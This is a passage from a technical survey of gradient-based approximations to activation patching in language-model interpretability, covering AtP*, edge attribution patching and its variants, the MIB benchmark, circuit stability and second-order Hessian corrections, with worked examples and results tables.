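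GradDrop's weakness is that it needs L extra backward passes, or about half that if it reuses intermediate results. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so for a 36-layer model GradDrop adds the equivalent of 72 forward passes, or 37 with reuse, before verification starts. By then, a researcher looking for the ten most important attention components may have found them all using plain AtP with the QK fix. In the paper's summary measure, which weights short lists heavily, GradDrop often makes AtP* score worse than AtP with the QK fix alone. GradDrop is worth using when a researcher needs a nearly complete list and a single false negative could add thousands of patches.

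GradDrop also helps less when there are many prompt pairs. Whether two effects nearly cancel tends to depend on the pair, so a neuron that scores close to zero on one pair usually scores higher on others, and averaging over pairs already helps keep it from being missed. Saturation seems to persist more across pairs, since the QK fix was still useful on the indirect-object set. In line with this, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair, AtP with only the QK fix for attention components over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs.

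The choice of metric made little difference to the rankings on the indirect-object prompts, but AtP* did notably worse when the team switched from noising to denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. The sigmoid example shows that a gradient can depend heavily on the starting point, but the QK fix already handles that case for queries and keys, so the cause must lie at least partly elsewhere. Researchers who patch in the denoising direction have less reason to rely on these results.

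### A bound on what AtP* still misses

Verification can't show that the unverified part of the list contains nothing important. For that, the team uses subsampling, which patches a random subset of components in each forward pass and includes each component with a small probability p. After many passes, the estimate for component n is

Î(n) = (average effect of subsets that contain n) − (average effect of subsets that do not)

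Each pass gives information about every component. The other components appear about equally often in both groups, so their contributions cancel on average. But with p = 0.01, 10,000 passes produce only about 100 subsets that contain any given component, so the estimate stays noisy until there are many passes.

The method rests on an additivity assumption, namely that the effect of patching a set of components is roughly the sum of their isolated effects. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a reminder that this can fail. The team worked out the consequences for a simple model in which components interact in pairs. The expected estimate is then

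isolated effect of n + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other components)

Suppose a component has an isolated effect of 0.5 and interacts with 200 others, each of which lowers its measured effect by 0.1 when patched in the same pass. The interactions sum to −20, so the expected estimate is 0.3 with p = 0.01 and −0.1 with p = 0.03. A smaller p reduces the bias but adds noise. The team tried 0.01 and 0.03, after finding early on that larger values did consistently worse.

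To turn this into a bound, take any component that AtP* ranks outside the top K and suppose that its isolated effect is at least θ in size. The data count against this if the subsampling estimate is well below θ relative to its standard error:

t = (θ − |Î(n)|) / standard error

Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages with unequal variances, converts t into a probability. For example, if the estimate is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01, a θ of 0.051 gives t = 3.1, which rules out an effect that large with about 99.9% confidence. To claim that no unverified component reaches θ, the team must rule out an effect of that size for each one, so the component with the weakest evidence determines the bound. It then looks for the smallest θ that passes.

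They applied this subsampling method to every component outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In a case with one sizeable false negative, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early. In a case with many prompt pairs and no large false negative, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. Subsampling also took much less compute there than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because it can draw a new pair for each pass instead of covering every pair separately.

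The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. In the example with 200 interactions and p = 0.01, more passes would narrow the uncertainty around 0.3, and the bound would eventually fall below the true effect of 0.5. The bound is least reliable for components that interact strongly with many others. The test also assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which the team found mostly true on inspection. For anyone who can spare the extra computation, the team suggests bootstrapping, a resampling method that doesn't assume normality.

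### Beyond small components in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues evaluated rankings, so their results do not show how closely an AtP* score matches the size of an effect. They did not count false positives or check whether the top components match circuits that researchers had found by hand. Their reference was the isolated effect, which can be small even for an important component if later layers compensate for the patch. *GIM* (2025) raises this problem for both gradient and patching methods. Averaging over 120 prompt pairs also gives little importance to components that matter for only one particular name, which the team saw in a few instances.

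They also tested only small components. They are less sure that AtP is a good approximation for whole layers, and suggest ordinary patching there, or patching in blocks or random subsets if there are too many combinations of layer and position. They used a toy model consisting only of a normalisation step to test Nanda's proposal to hold the divisor in layer normalisation fixed. Holding it fixed reliably helped when the base and source vectors were more than 60 degrees apart and the source's component along the base vector was no larger than the base vector itself. It mostly hurt for small changes, which is a reason not to do it when patching heads and neurons, since patching these usually changes the residual stream only a little.

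The team thought it likely that the results would carry over to other language models, but did not rule out different behaviour in much larger models or unusual architectures. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* supports the caution about architecture. In GR00T N1.7, another robot-control model, plain attribution patching agreed with exact patching almost perfectly (r = 0.946). In π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign for direction words. For the other types of change, the estimates tracked the exact effects reasonably well in early layers but increasingly understated them in later ones. Good agreement in one model is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another, even if both are used for similar tasks, and researchers need to run some exact patches on a new model before relying on the gradients.

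## Finding circuits by scoring edges

A circuit consists of components and the connections between them, and it should reproduce the behaviour on its own. Unlike a ranked list of components, it shows how the components work together. Most fast methods build a circuit by scoring the connections, keeping those with the largest scores and testing the result.

### Edge attribution patching

These methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually the attention heads, MLP layers, token embeddings and logits. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so there is an edge from every node to every node that runs after it. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of a head count separately, and GPT-2 XL has more than 2.2 million. Patching the edge from u to v means giving v the source output of u while every other node still receives u's ordinary output.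 Testing every edge this way takes one forward pass per edge.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all these effects together. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

score(u, v) = δ_u · ∂M/∂h_v

Here δ_u is u's output in the source run minus its output in the base run, and h_v is v's input in the base run. Because h_v is a sum, a small change in u's contribution changes h_v by the same amount, so all the edges into v share one gradient. EAP therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

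By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving u add up to u's own attribution patching score. If u's only two outgoing edges score +2.0 and −1.9, u scores only 0.1, although the edge scores still show both effects. This kind of cancellation hid some neurons in Pythia-12B. To score a whole component, *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the absolute scores of its edges, which would give 3.9 here.

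Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute value and keep the top k, where the researcher chooses k.

EAP fails with KL divergence, the metric Conmy and colleagues had recommended for circuit searches. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, and it suits any task because it needs no list of right and wrong answers. Before any patch, the two sets of predictions are identical, so the divergence is zero, the lowest value it can take. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge scores zero. For example, if a model gives two names equal probability and a patch raises the log-odds of one name by 2, that name's probability rises to 0.88 and the KL divergence to 0.43, but EAP's estimate of the change in divergence is zero. Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using metrics such as the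 logit difference.

### The comparison with ACDC

The main competitor was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a search method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts at the output and patches edges one at a time. If patching an edge changes the metric by less than a threshold, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Each measurement therefore depends on which edges the search has already removed, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model. But ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests.

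Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had found by hand: the indirect-object task, completing a Python docstring, and "greater-than", in which the model must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. Treating the hand-found circuits as correct, they computed the share of true edges that each method recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included at each threshold, then measured the area under the resulting curve. EAP had the largest area on two tasks and the largest average across all three, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest area on the remaining task. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

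This result is surprising because EAP only approximates the exact patches that ACDC runs, and it did not approximate them well. On the docstring task, which uses a small model, the EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and overstated them by a factor of about two. The worst outliers were edges from the embeddings, for which M changed quickly at the start of the patch and then levelled off.

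Part of the explanation is that a top-k rule uses only the order of the scores, so a uniform overestimate doesn't change which edges are kept. Another part is that success is measured by agreement with hand-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. A method can match one closely without finding a subgraph that performs the task. Syed and colleagues also found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone, and they recommend using EAP this way.

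### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

EAP has the same weakness as attribution patching when the base run is in a flat region. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a remedy from research on which input tokens matter to a model's output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with its average along the straight line between two inputs. Combining it with EAP gives EAP-IG:

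score(u, v) = δ_u · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂h_v, with the gradient taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the base and source prompts. The model runs on m blends of the two, which is possible because embeddings, unlike words, can be averaged. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP.

The two-key attention head from the discussion of saturation shows the benefit of averaging slopes. When its score difference goes from 8 to −2, the attention weight changes by −0.88, but the gradient at 8 gives an estimate of −0.003. The average slope at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 is 0.075, which gives an estimate of −0.75. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, since its gradient is zero only for the unblended base prompt.

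Adding steps does not make the EAP-IG score equal an edge's isolated effect, however, because the blend changes the whole input and not just that edge. Suppose M is the product of two components' outputs, a and b, which are both 1 in the base run and 0 in the source run. Patching a alone takes M from 1 to 0, and the ordinary gradient gives this effect of −1 exactly. Along the blended path b shrinks too, so the average gradient with respect to a tends to 0.5 as steps are added, and a scores −0.5. The scores of a and b add up to −1, the effect of patching both together, so EAP-IG comes closer to dividing up a joint effect than to measuring isolated ones.

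That fits what Hanna and colleagues found when they compared the scores with exact patching on GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately. But its scores correlated better with the exact effects (above 0.8 on all six tasks), and it identified more of the top edges, though only among roughly the first 50.

EAP-IG needs only a few steps. With two steps, it found an unfaithful circuit for greater-than, but with any larger number the circuits were about equally faithful, and the team settled on five. Averaging just two gradients, one from each unblended prompt, worked nearly as well. EAP-IG clearly beat this shortcut only on subject-verb agreement.

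### Faithfulness as the test

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits directly. They build a circuit backwards from the logits, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This avoids a problem with simply taking the top k edges, which can include heads whose outputs lead nowhere. They then run the model on the base prompt with every edge outside the circuit patched to its source value, and compute

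faithfulness = (M of circuit − M of source run) / (M of base run − M of source run)

In the indirect-object task, the source prompts replace the second "John" with a third name. This lowers the average M from 3.80 in the base run to 0.03 in the source run. A circuit with an average M of 2.29 has a faithfulness of 0.60. The target was a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits of up to 1,000 edges were completely unfaithful, in part because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the other methods ranked highly. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no edges left once the team removed nodes without inputs. On the indirect-object task, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off near 0.6 faithfulness, while circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8, so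 approximation error lowers faithfulness on this task. Exact scores had no such clear advantage on completing "Tirana, the capital of" or on naming the category a word belongs to.

The same experiments showed that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known circuit and still be unfaithful. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for greater-than reached 51%. A single missing edge can cut a circuit off from information it needs while barely changing the number of shared nodes.

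Overlap can also mislead when researchers compare tasks. The circuits for capitals and for word categories have a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A symmetric measure of overlap gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference.

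A circuit can have high faithfulness even if it omits components that work against the behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the correct name's logit. Hanna and colleagues selected edges by absolute score to include these components, but they had no satisfactory test of whether a circuit is complete.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Three methods from 2025 are meant to improve the scores without patching additional components. Two of them, RelP and GIM, keep the single backward pass but change how it treats certain nonlinear steps. The third, EAP-GP, changes the path along which EAP-IG averages gradients.

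*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to the inputs that contributed to it. Its score is still the patch direction times a vector of coefficients, but the coefficients no longer form a true gradient. For layer normalisation, it holds the divisor constant, as Nanda, a co-author, had suggested. For an activation function of the form x·g(x), it holds g(x) constant. In models where one MLP signal multiplies another, it also halves what passes back through the product.

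The rule for activation functions replaces the slope of the curve at a point with the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, has a value of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08 at x = 1. If a patch changes x from 1 to 0, the output changes by −0.84, which the rule predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts −1.08. If a patch changes x from 1 to 2, the output changes by 1.11, and the gradient's prediction of 1.08 is closer than the rule's 0.84. The rule therefore suits patches that mostly remove a signal, and experiments are needed to test how well it works in practice.

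Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran that experiment on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. They measured the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects of patching at three kinds of site:

| Model | MLP outputs: attribution patching → RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching → RelP | Residual stream: attribution patching → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
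| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

RelP's gains are largest where attribution patching was known to fail. However, the first MLP layer alone could account for much of the jump in GPT-2 Small, since one large outlier can ruin a correlation. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm and saw no improvement on the residual stream, which suggests that RelP's gain there comes more from the rule for activation functions than from the fixed divisor. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP did better than attribution patching, but its results were still not good.

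Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed only one backward pass.

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) starts from a different complaint. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the retitled revision of *GIM*, argue that the isolated effect itself can be the wrong target. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering the attention score of either position shifts the weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged. Only lowering both reveals that the head depends on them. If w_j is the attention weight on position j and g_j is the gradient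 of M with respect to that weight, the gradient for the attention score s_j is

∂M/∂s_j = w_j · Σₖ wₖ(g_j − gₖ)

With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.005 for the first position. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which flattens the weights. At a temperature of 2, which the team used, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the formula gives 0.031.

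AtP* also recomputes the softmax, but does so to estimate the isolated effect more accurately. GIM instead estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together, so its scores need not match the isolated effects of single heads.

GIM also holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant and halves the gradient wherever two signals that depend on the same input are multiplied together. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 180. Setting x to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the contribution of x once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180, but it makes the estimate worse for small changes. When x falls from 3 to 2.9, the product changes by −11.8, while the ordinary gradient predicts −12 and the halved gradient predicts −6. Edin and colleagues call the correction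 an oversimplification and defend it on its results.

The GIM paper tested the parts of its method by removing one at a time, on the task of scoring input tokens, which takes less compute. Removing the halving or the fixed divisor usually worsened results the most. Removing the softmax correction, the paper's main idea, often changed little, with exceptions such as hate-speech detection in one Qwen model.

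*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that for an edge in the indirect-object task, the gradient was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the straight line between the two prompts. EAP-IG, with only five sample points, wastes some of them there. EAP-GP instead chooses each next point by taking a gradient descent step that brings the model's output closer to its output in the source run, and then averages the gradients at those points.

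With 97.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges removed, EAP-GP's circuits for the indirect-object task had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On the greater-than task, all three methods had a faithfulness above 96%. EAP-GP took 233 seconds on the indirect-object task, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

The theoretical case for EAP-GP is weaker than these results. An exact integral should include flat stretches, since M does not change there, and EAP-GP's update rule does not by itself make the path end at the source activation. Zhang and colleagues also found that faithfulness fell in some cases with more than five steps, whereas a numerical integral should improve with more points.

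### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these papers chose its own tasks and measures, so their gains are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test, which covers four tasks for circuits: the indirect-object task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenge set. The four main models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task. For example, GPT-2 Small answers 92% of the indirect-object prompts correctly but only 6% of the colour questions.

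The benchmark fixes the source prompt for every base prompt and scores a method over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the method's circuit when it keeps a proportion k of the edges. The two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk (circuit performance ratio; higher is better)

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk (circuit-model distance; 0 is best)

A method whose circuits all behave exactly like the full model gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits all had twice the model's logit difference, it would get a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1. So CPR rewards finding the components that push towards the right answer, and a high value does not mean that the circuits behave like the model. Both formulas give every value of k equal weight, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges determine four-fifths of either measure, although researchers who want a circuit small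 enough to study care mostly about circuits with at most 2% of the edges.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods did best, along with methods that train a mask over the edges. Edin and colleagues later added GIM to the comparison. These are CPR scores on the public test set; the average covers all eleven combinations of model and task in their comparison:

| Method | Average | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
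|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact edge patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG combined with a trained mask | – | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

EAP scored far above chance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, but no better than chance on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching scored highest on GPT-2 Small but below EAP-IG on both Qwen tasks. Exact patching has no approximation error, so at least part of the difference between the methods must come from how well isolated effects predict the behaviour of a whole circuit.

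GIM leads only on CPR, and performed about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones. This improves CPR but makes no difference to CMD, because they rank edges by absolute score when measuring CMD. GIM has therefore not yet shown an advantage over EAP-IG on this benchmark for explaining the model's behaviour with harmful components included.

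A public competition followed, and according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective entries for finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable.

### How much a circuit changes with the prompts

Circuits vary a good deal with the data, so it is no surprise that filtering helps. Running EAP-IG again on a fresh set of prompts from the same distribution gives a significantly different circuit, a problem that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) aims to reduce. That paper measures stability by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 100 have an index of only 0.33.

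*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability to three stages. An edge's importance differs from one prompt to the next, so its average over a finite set of prompts is uncertain, and a cut-off then lets small differences in that average decide whether the edge is included. The variation between prompts also appeared with exact patching on GPT-2 Small, so better gradients would not remove it. That check was feasible only for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and the wider results cover EAP and its variants on three simple tasks.

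Some of this variation may be harmless. Many edges near the cut-off have almost the same score, and swapping one for another hardly affects what the circuit does. The Jaccard index gives such a swap as much weight as the loss of a crucial edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* therefore leaves open the possibility that there is a stable core of edges with a changing periphery.

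Some of the variation in discovered circuits comes from mixing prompt templates. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. Averaging over all templates could produce a circuit that the model uses for none of them. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the paper's scoring method, CEAP, found circuits that were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG and about as faithful. A method can therefore gain stability without losing faithfulness, so a faithfulness score alone is weak evidence of whether another sample of prompts would lead to the same edges.

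### What a reported circuit should state

Any report should state the source prompt at the top, because it decides which behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain. It also affects the faithfulness score. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.29 has a faithfulness of 0.60 if the base and source runs give 3.80 and 0.03. If the source prompt swapped the two names and gave −3.50 instead, the same 2.29 would mean a faithfulness of 0.79. Readers therefore need the two unpatched values as well as the faithfulness. They also need to know what replaces the edges outside the circuit, since some researchers use source activations and others use averages or zeros.

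The circuit that a search finds can depend on the metric, the scoring method, the number of steps if the method averages gradients, the rule for selecting edges, and whether that rule uses absolute scores. A single circuit at one size shows little about how sensitive the result is to these choices. Researchers can learn much more by plotting faithfulness against circuit size on prompts held out from the search and comparing the curve with that of random circuits of the same sizes.

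A researcher can test a circuit's stability by repeating the search on resampled prompts and reporting how often each edge appears. An edge found in 95 of 100 searches deserves more confidence than one found in 40, even if both are in the published diagram. Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish the score of every edge, so that later comparisons can give more weight to the important ones. Exact patching takes little compute for the few edges on which an explanation depends, and its results are worth reporting next to the estimates.

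## Measuring and correcting the second-order error

AtP* and RelP each repair particular nonlinear steps. Zhang and Wang instead estimate the error of attribution patching directly, from the Taylor terms that it leaves out:

error = M(a + δ) − M(a) − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The second derivatives in H reflect all the computation downstream of the component. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit distance along the patch, the remainder after the quadratic term is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the patch cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. Zhang and Wang compute the quadratic term and add it to the estimate.

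### A second backward pass

The full Hessian can be very large. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 coordinates at each position, which makes about 590,000 second derivatives. But the correction needs only the single number δᵀHδ, and a technique that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 gives it without building the matrix:

1. Run the model on the base prompt and compute the gradient g = ∇M with a backward pass, keeping a record of that pass's own operations.
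2. Multiply g by the fixed patch direction δ to get one number, g · δ.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number to the activation.
4. Multiply the result by δ, halve it and add it to the first-order estimate.

Step 3 gives the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hδ, because the derivative of g · δ with respect to aᵢ is Σⱼ δⱼ · ∂²M/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ. On GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang measured 1.1 seconds per prompt with the correction and 0.4 seconds without it.

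If M(a) = eᵃ, patching a from 0 to 1 has a true effect of about 1.718. The first derivative at 0 is 1, so attribution patching gives 1. The second derivative at 0 is also 1, so the second-order correction adds 0.5 and the estimate becomes 1.5.

To reduce the remaining error, Zhang and Wang split the patch into K equal steps and take both derivatives afresh at the start of each one:

estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ / (2K²)], with aₖ = a + kδ/K for k = 0, …, K − 1

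Each step is 1/K as long as the whole patch, so the bound on its remainder is 1/K³ as large. The remainders of the K steps therefore add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). In the example, the first of two steps contributes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. At a = 0.5 both derivatives are 1.649, so the second step contributes 1.031. The sum is 1.656, which is off by 0.063, while a single step is off by 0.218. Five steps give 1.707.

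Correcting in a single step can also make the estimate worse. If the patch takes a from 0 to −3, the true effect is −0.95 and the first-order estimate is −3. The correction adds 4.5, giving +1.5, which has a larger error and the wrong sign. This happens because the correction applies the curvature at 0 to the whole distance, although the curvature is much smaller over most of the path. Using five corrected steps instead gives −0.88.

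### Accuracy on the most important heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B, with the log-probability of the right token as the metric. They took the five heads with the largest isolated effects and divided the average error of their estimates by the range of the true effects. These are the results for some of their fourteen combinations of model and task:

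| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Per-head integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
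| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

Five steps removed 82% of the error on Llama-3.1-8B's indirect-object prompts. A single step more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, much as in the patch from 0 to −3. Zhang and Wang had predicted trouble on Pythia-410M because the patches there are unusually large.

On factual completion, the correction with five steps removed only 6% to 23% of the error across the five models tested, and the estimates for the top heads were still off by 32% to 64% of the range of true effects.

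The correction looks much better than this when results are summarised over all heads. On the factual prompts for Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median error over all heads and prompts by 72%, but reduced the error on the top five heads by only about 4%. Most heads have small effects, so the median mostly reflects heads that researchers would leave out of a circuit. Another prominent result, a drop from 7.41% to 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, is hard to interpret because, according to a note on the same results, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers the task needs.

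The remaining errors do not shrink as a Taylor remainder would. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object prompts, using five steps instead of one reduced the error from 47.48% to 18.03%, but at the 1/K² rate it would have fallen to about 2%. Integrated gradients should also approach the exact effect here as points are added, because Zhang and Wang moved one head at a time along its own path from base to source. But going from 10 to 35 points raised the error slightly, from 17.26% to 18.47%.

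They describe this as diminishing returns from extra steps. For a smooth function, the estimate would keep improving, so something else must contribute. M may change so abruptly along the path that the sample points miss the change, rounding may affect the estimates, or the derivatives and the exact patches may describe slightly different interventions. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, and until someone does, the theoretical bound is of little use for judging accuracy on such tasks.

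Integrated Hessians, a method for measuring interactions between features, did worse than the five-step correction on all nine tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, which is unsurprising because it is meant to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

### Network curvature and local curvature

Zhang and Wang's central claim is that the error comes from how the downstream network responds, and that the nonlinearity at the patched component matters much less. For attention heads, this follows because Zhang and Wang patch the head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map. Any curvature must therefore arise later.

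For MLP neurons patched just before their activation function f, Zhang and Wang compared the local curvature |f″(z)|, where z is the neuron's input, with |d²M/dz²|, the curvature of the metric M through the whole network. The network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² made them worse, with errors above 750%.

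These two quantities are not directly comparable, however. Writing h = f(z) for the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) · dM/dh + f′(z)² · d²M/dh²

The first term is the activation function's curvature scaled by dM/dh, the neuron's effect on M. The second is the curvature of the downstream network. The local formula leaves out dM/dh. Suppose two neurons both have f″(z) = 0.8 and everything after them is linear. If M rises by 10 per unit of one neuron's output and by 0.1 per unit of the other's, their network curvatures are 8 and 0.08, although all the curvature comes from the activation functions. A large ratio and a low correlation are therefore weak evidence that the curvature arises downstream.

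Patching neurons before and after their activation function separates the two sources of error better. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% for neurons patched before the function and 6.2% for neurons patched after it. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 35.2% and 4.3%. The downstream network is the same in both cases, so most of the error for these neurons comes from their own activation function, contrary to the central claim. The HVP correction works whichever source is larger, because the full second derivative includes both terms.

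Zhang and Wang list AtP* among the fixes that use only local curvature, but the method Kramár and colleagues published uses no second derivatives. Its softmax repair is local only in the sense that it computes one step exactly and linearises the others. GradDrop, which acts on every layer of the model, is not local even in that sense.

Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main results but reimplemented it for a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the HVP correction reduced it to 1.0%. However, this is not a fair test of AtP*. They describe their version as linearising the softmax, which AtP* computes exactly. They also say it needs the same compute as attribution patching, although GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each of this model's 24 layers. Finally, the comparison scores head outputs, whereas the softmax correction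 in AtP* applies to queries and keys.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang also use the quadratic term to predict which estimates to distrust. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. For eᵃ, as a goes from 0 to 1, R is 0.5, but the actual error is 0.718 times the estimate because the higher-order terms have the same sign as the quadratic one.

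The score was tested on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, with an estimate counted as unreliable if its relative error was above 50%. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, so a randomly chosen unreliable estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen reliable one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the unreliable estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were unreliable. Out of 1,000 estimates, 400 would be flagged, 144 of them correctly, and about 18 unreliable estimates would be missed.

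The score did much better when the components were divided into quarters, either by the length of the patch or by the size of the true effect. In every quarter except the lowest, the AUC was above 0.97 for all the models tested. The poor overall figure comes from components with tiny patches or effects, whose relative errors can be large without mattering much. A researcher can exclude tiny patches in advance, but excluding tiny true effects requires running the exact patches that the score is supposed to avoid.

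Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with attribution patching, flagging those with high scores and correcting only those. On GPT-2 Small, correcting the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. This saving is misleading for the one-step method, because computing R already requires δᵀHδ, and the correction then takes only one addition. Flagging can save compute only if the correction itself takes more compute, as with the multi-step version or an exact patch.

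Attribution patching ranks head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 Small 27th instead of 7th on the indirect-object task. The head's exact effect is 0.765, the first-order estimate is 0.174 and the corrected estimate is 0.404. The correction moves the head up to 12th, but the estimate is still only about half the true value. The score is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, so the head is flagged.

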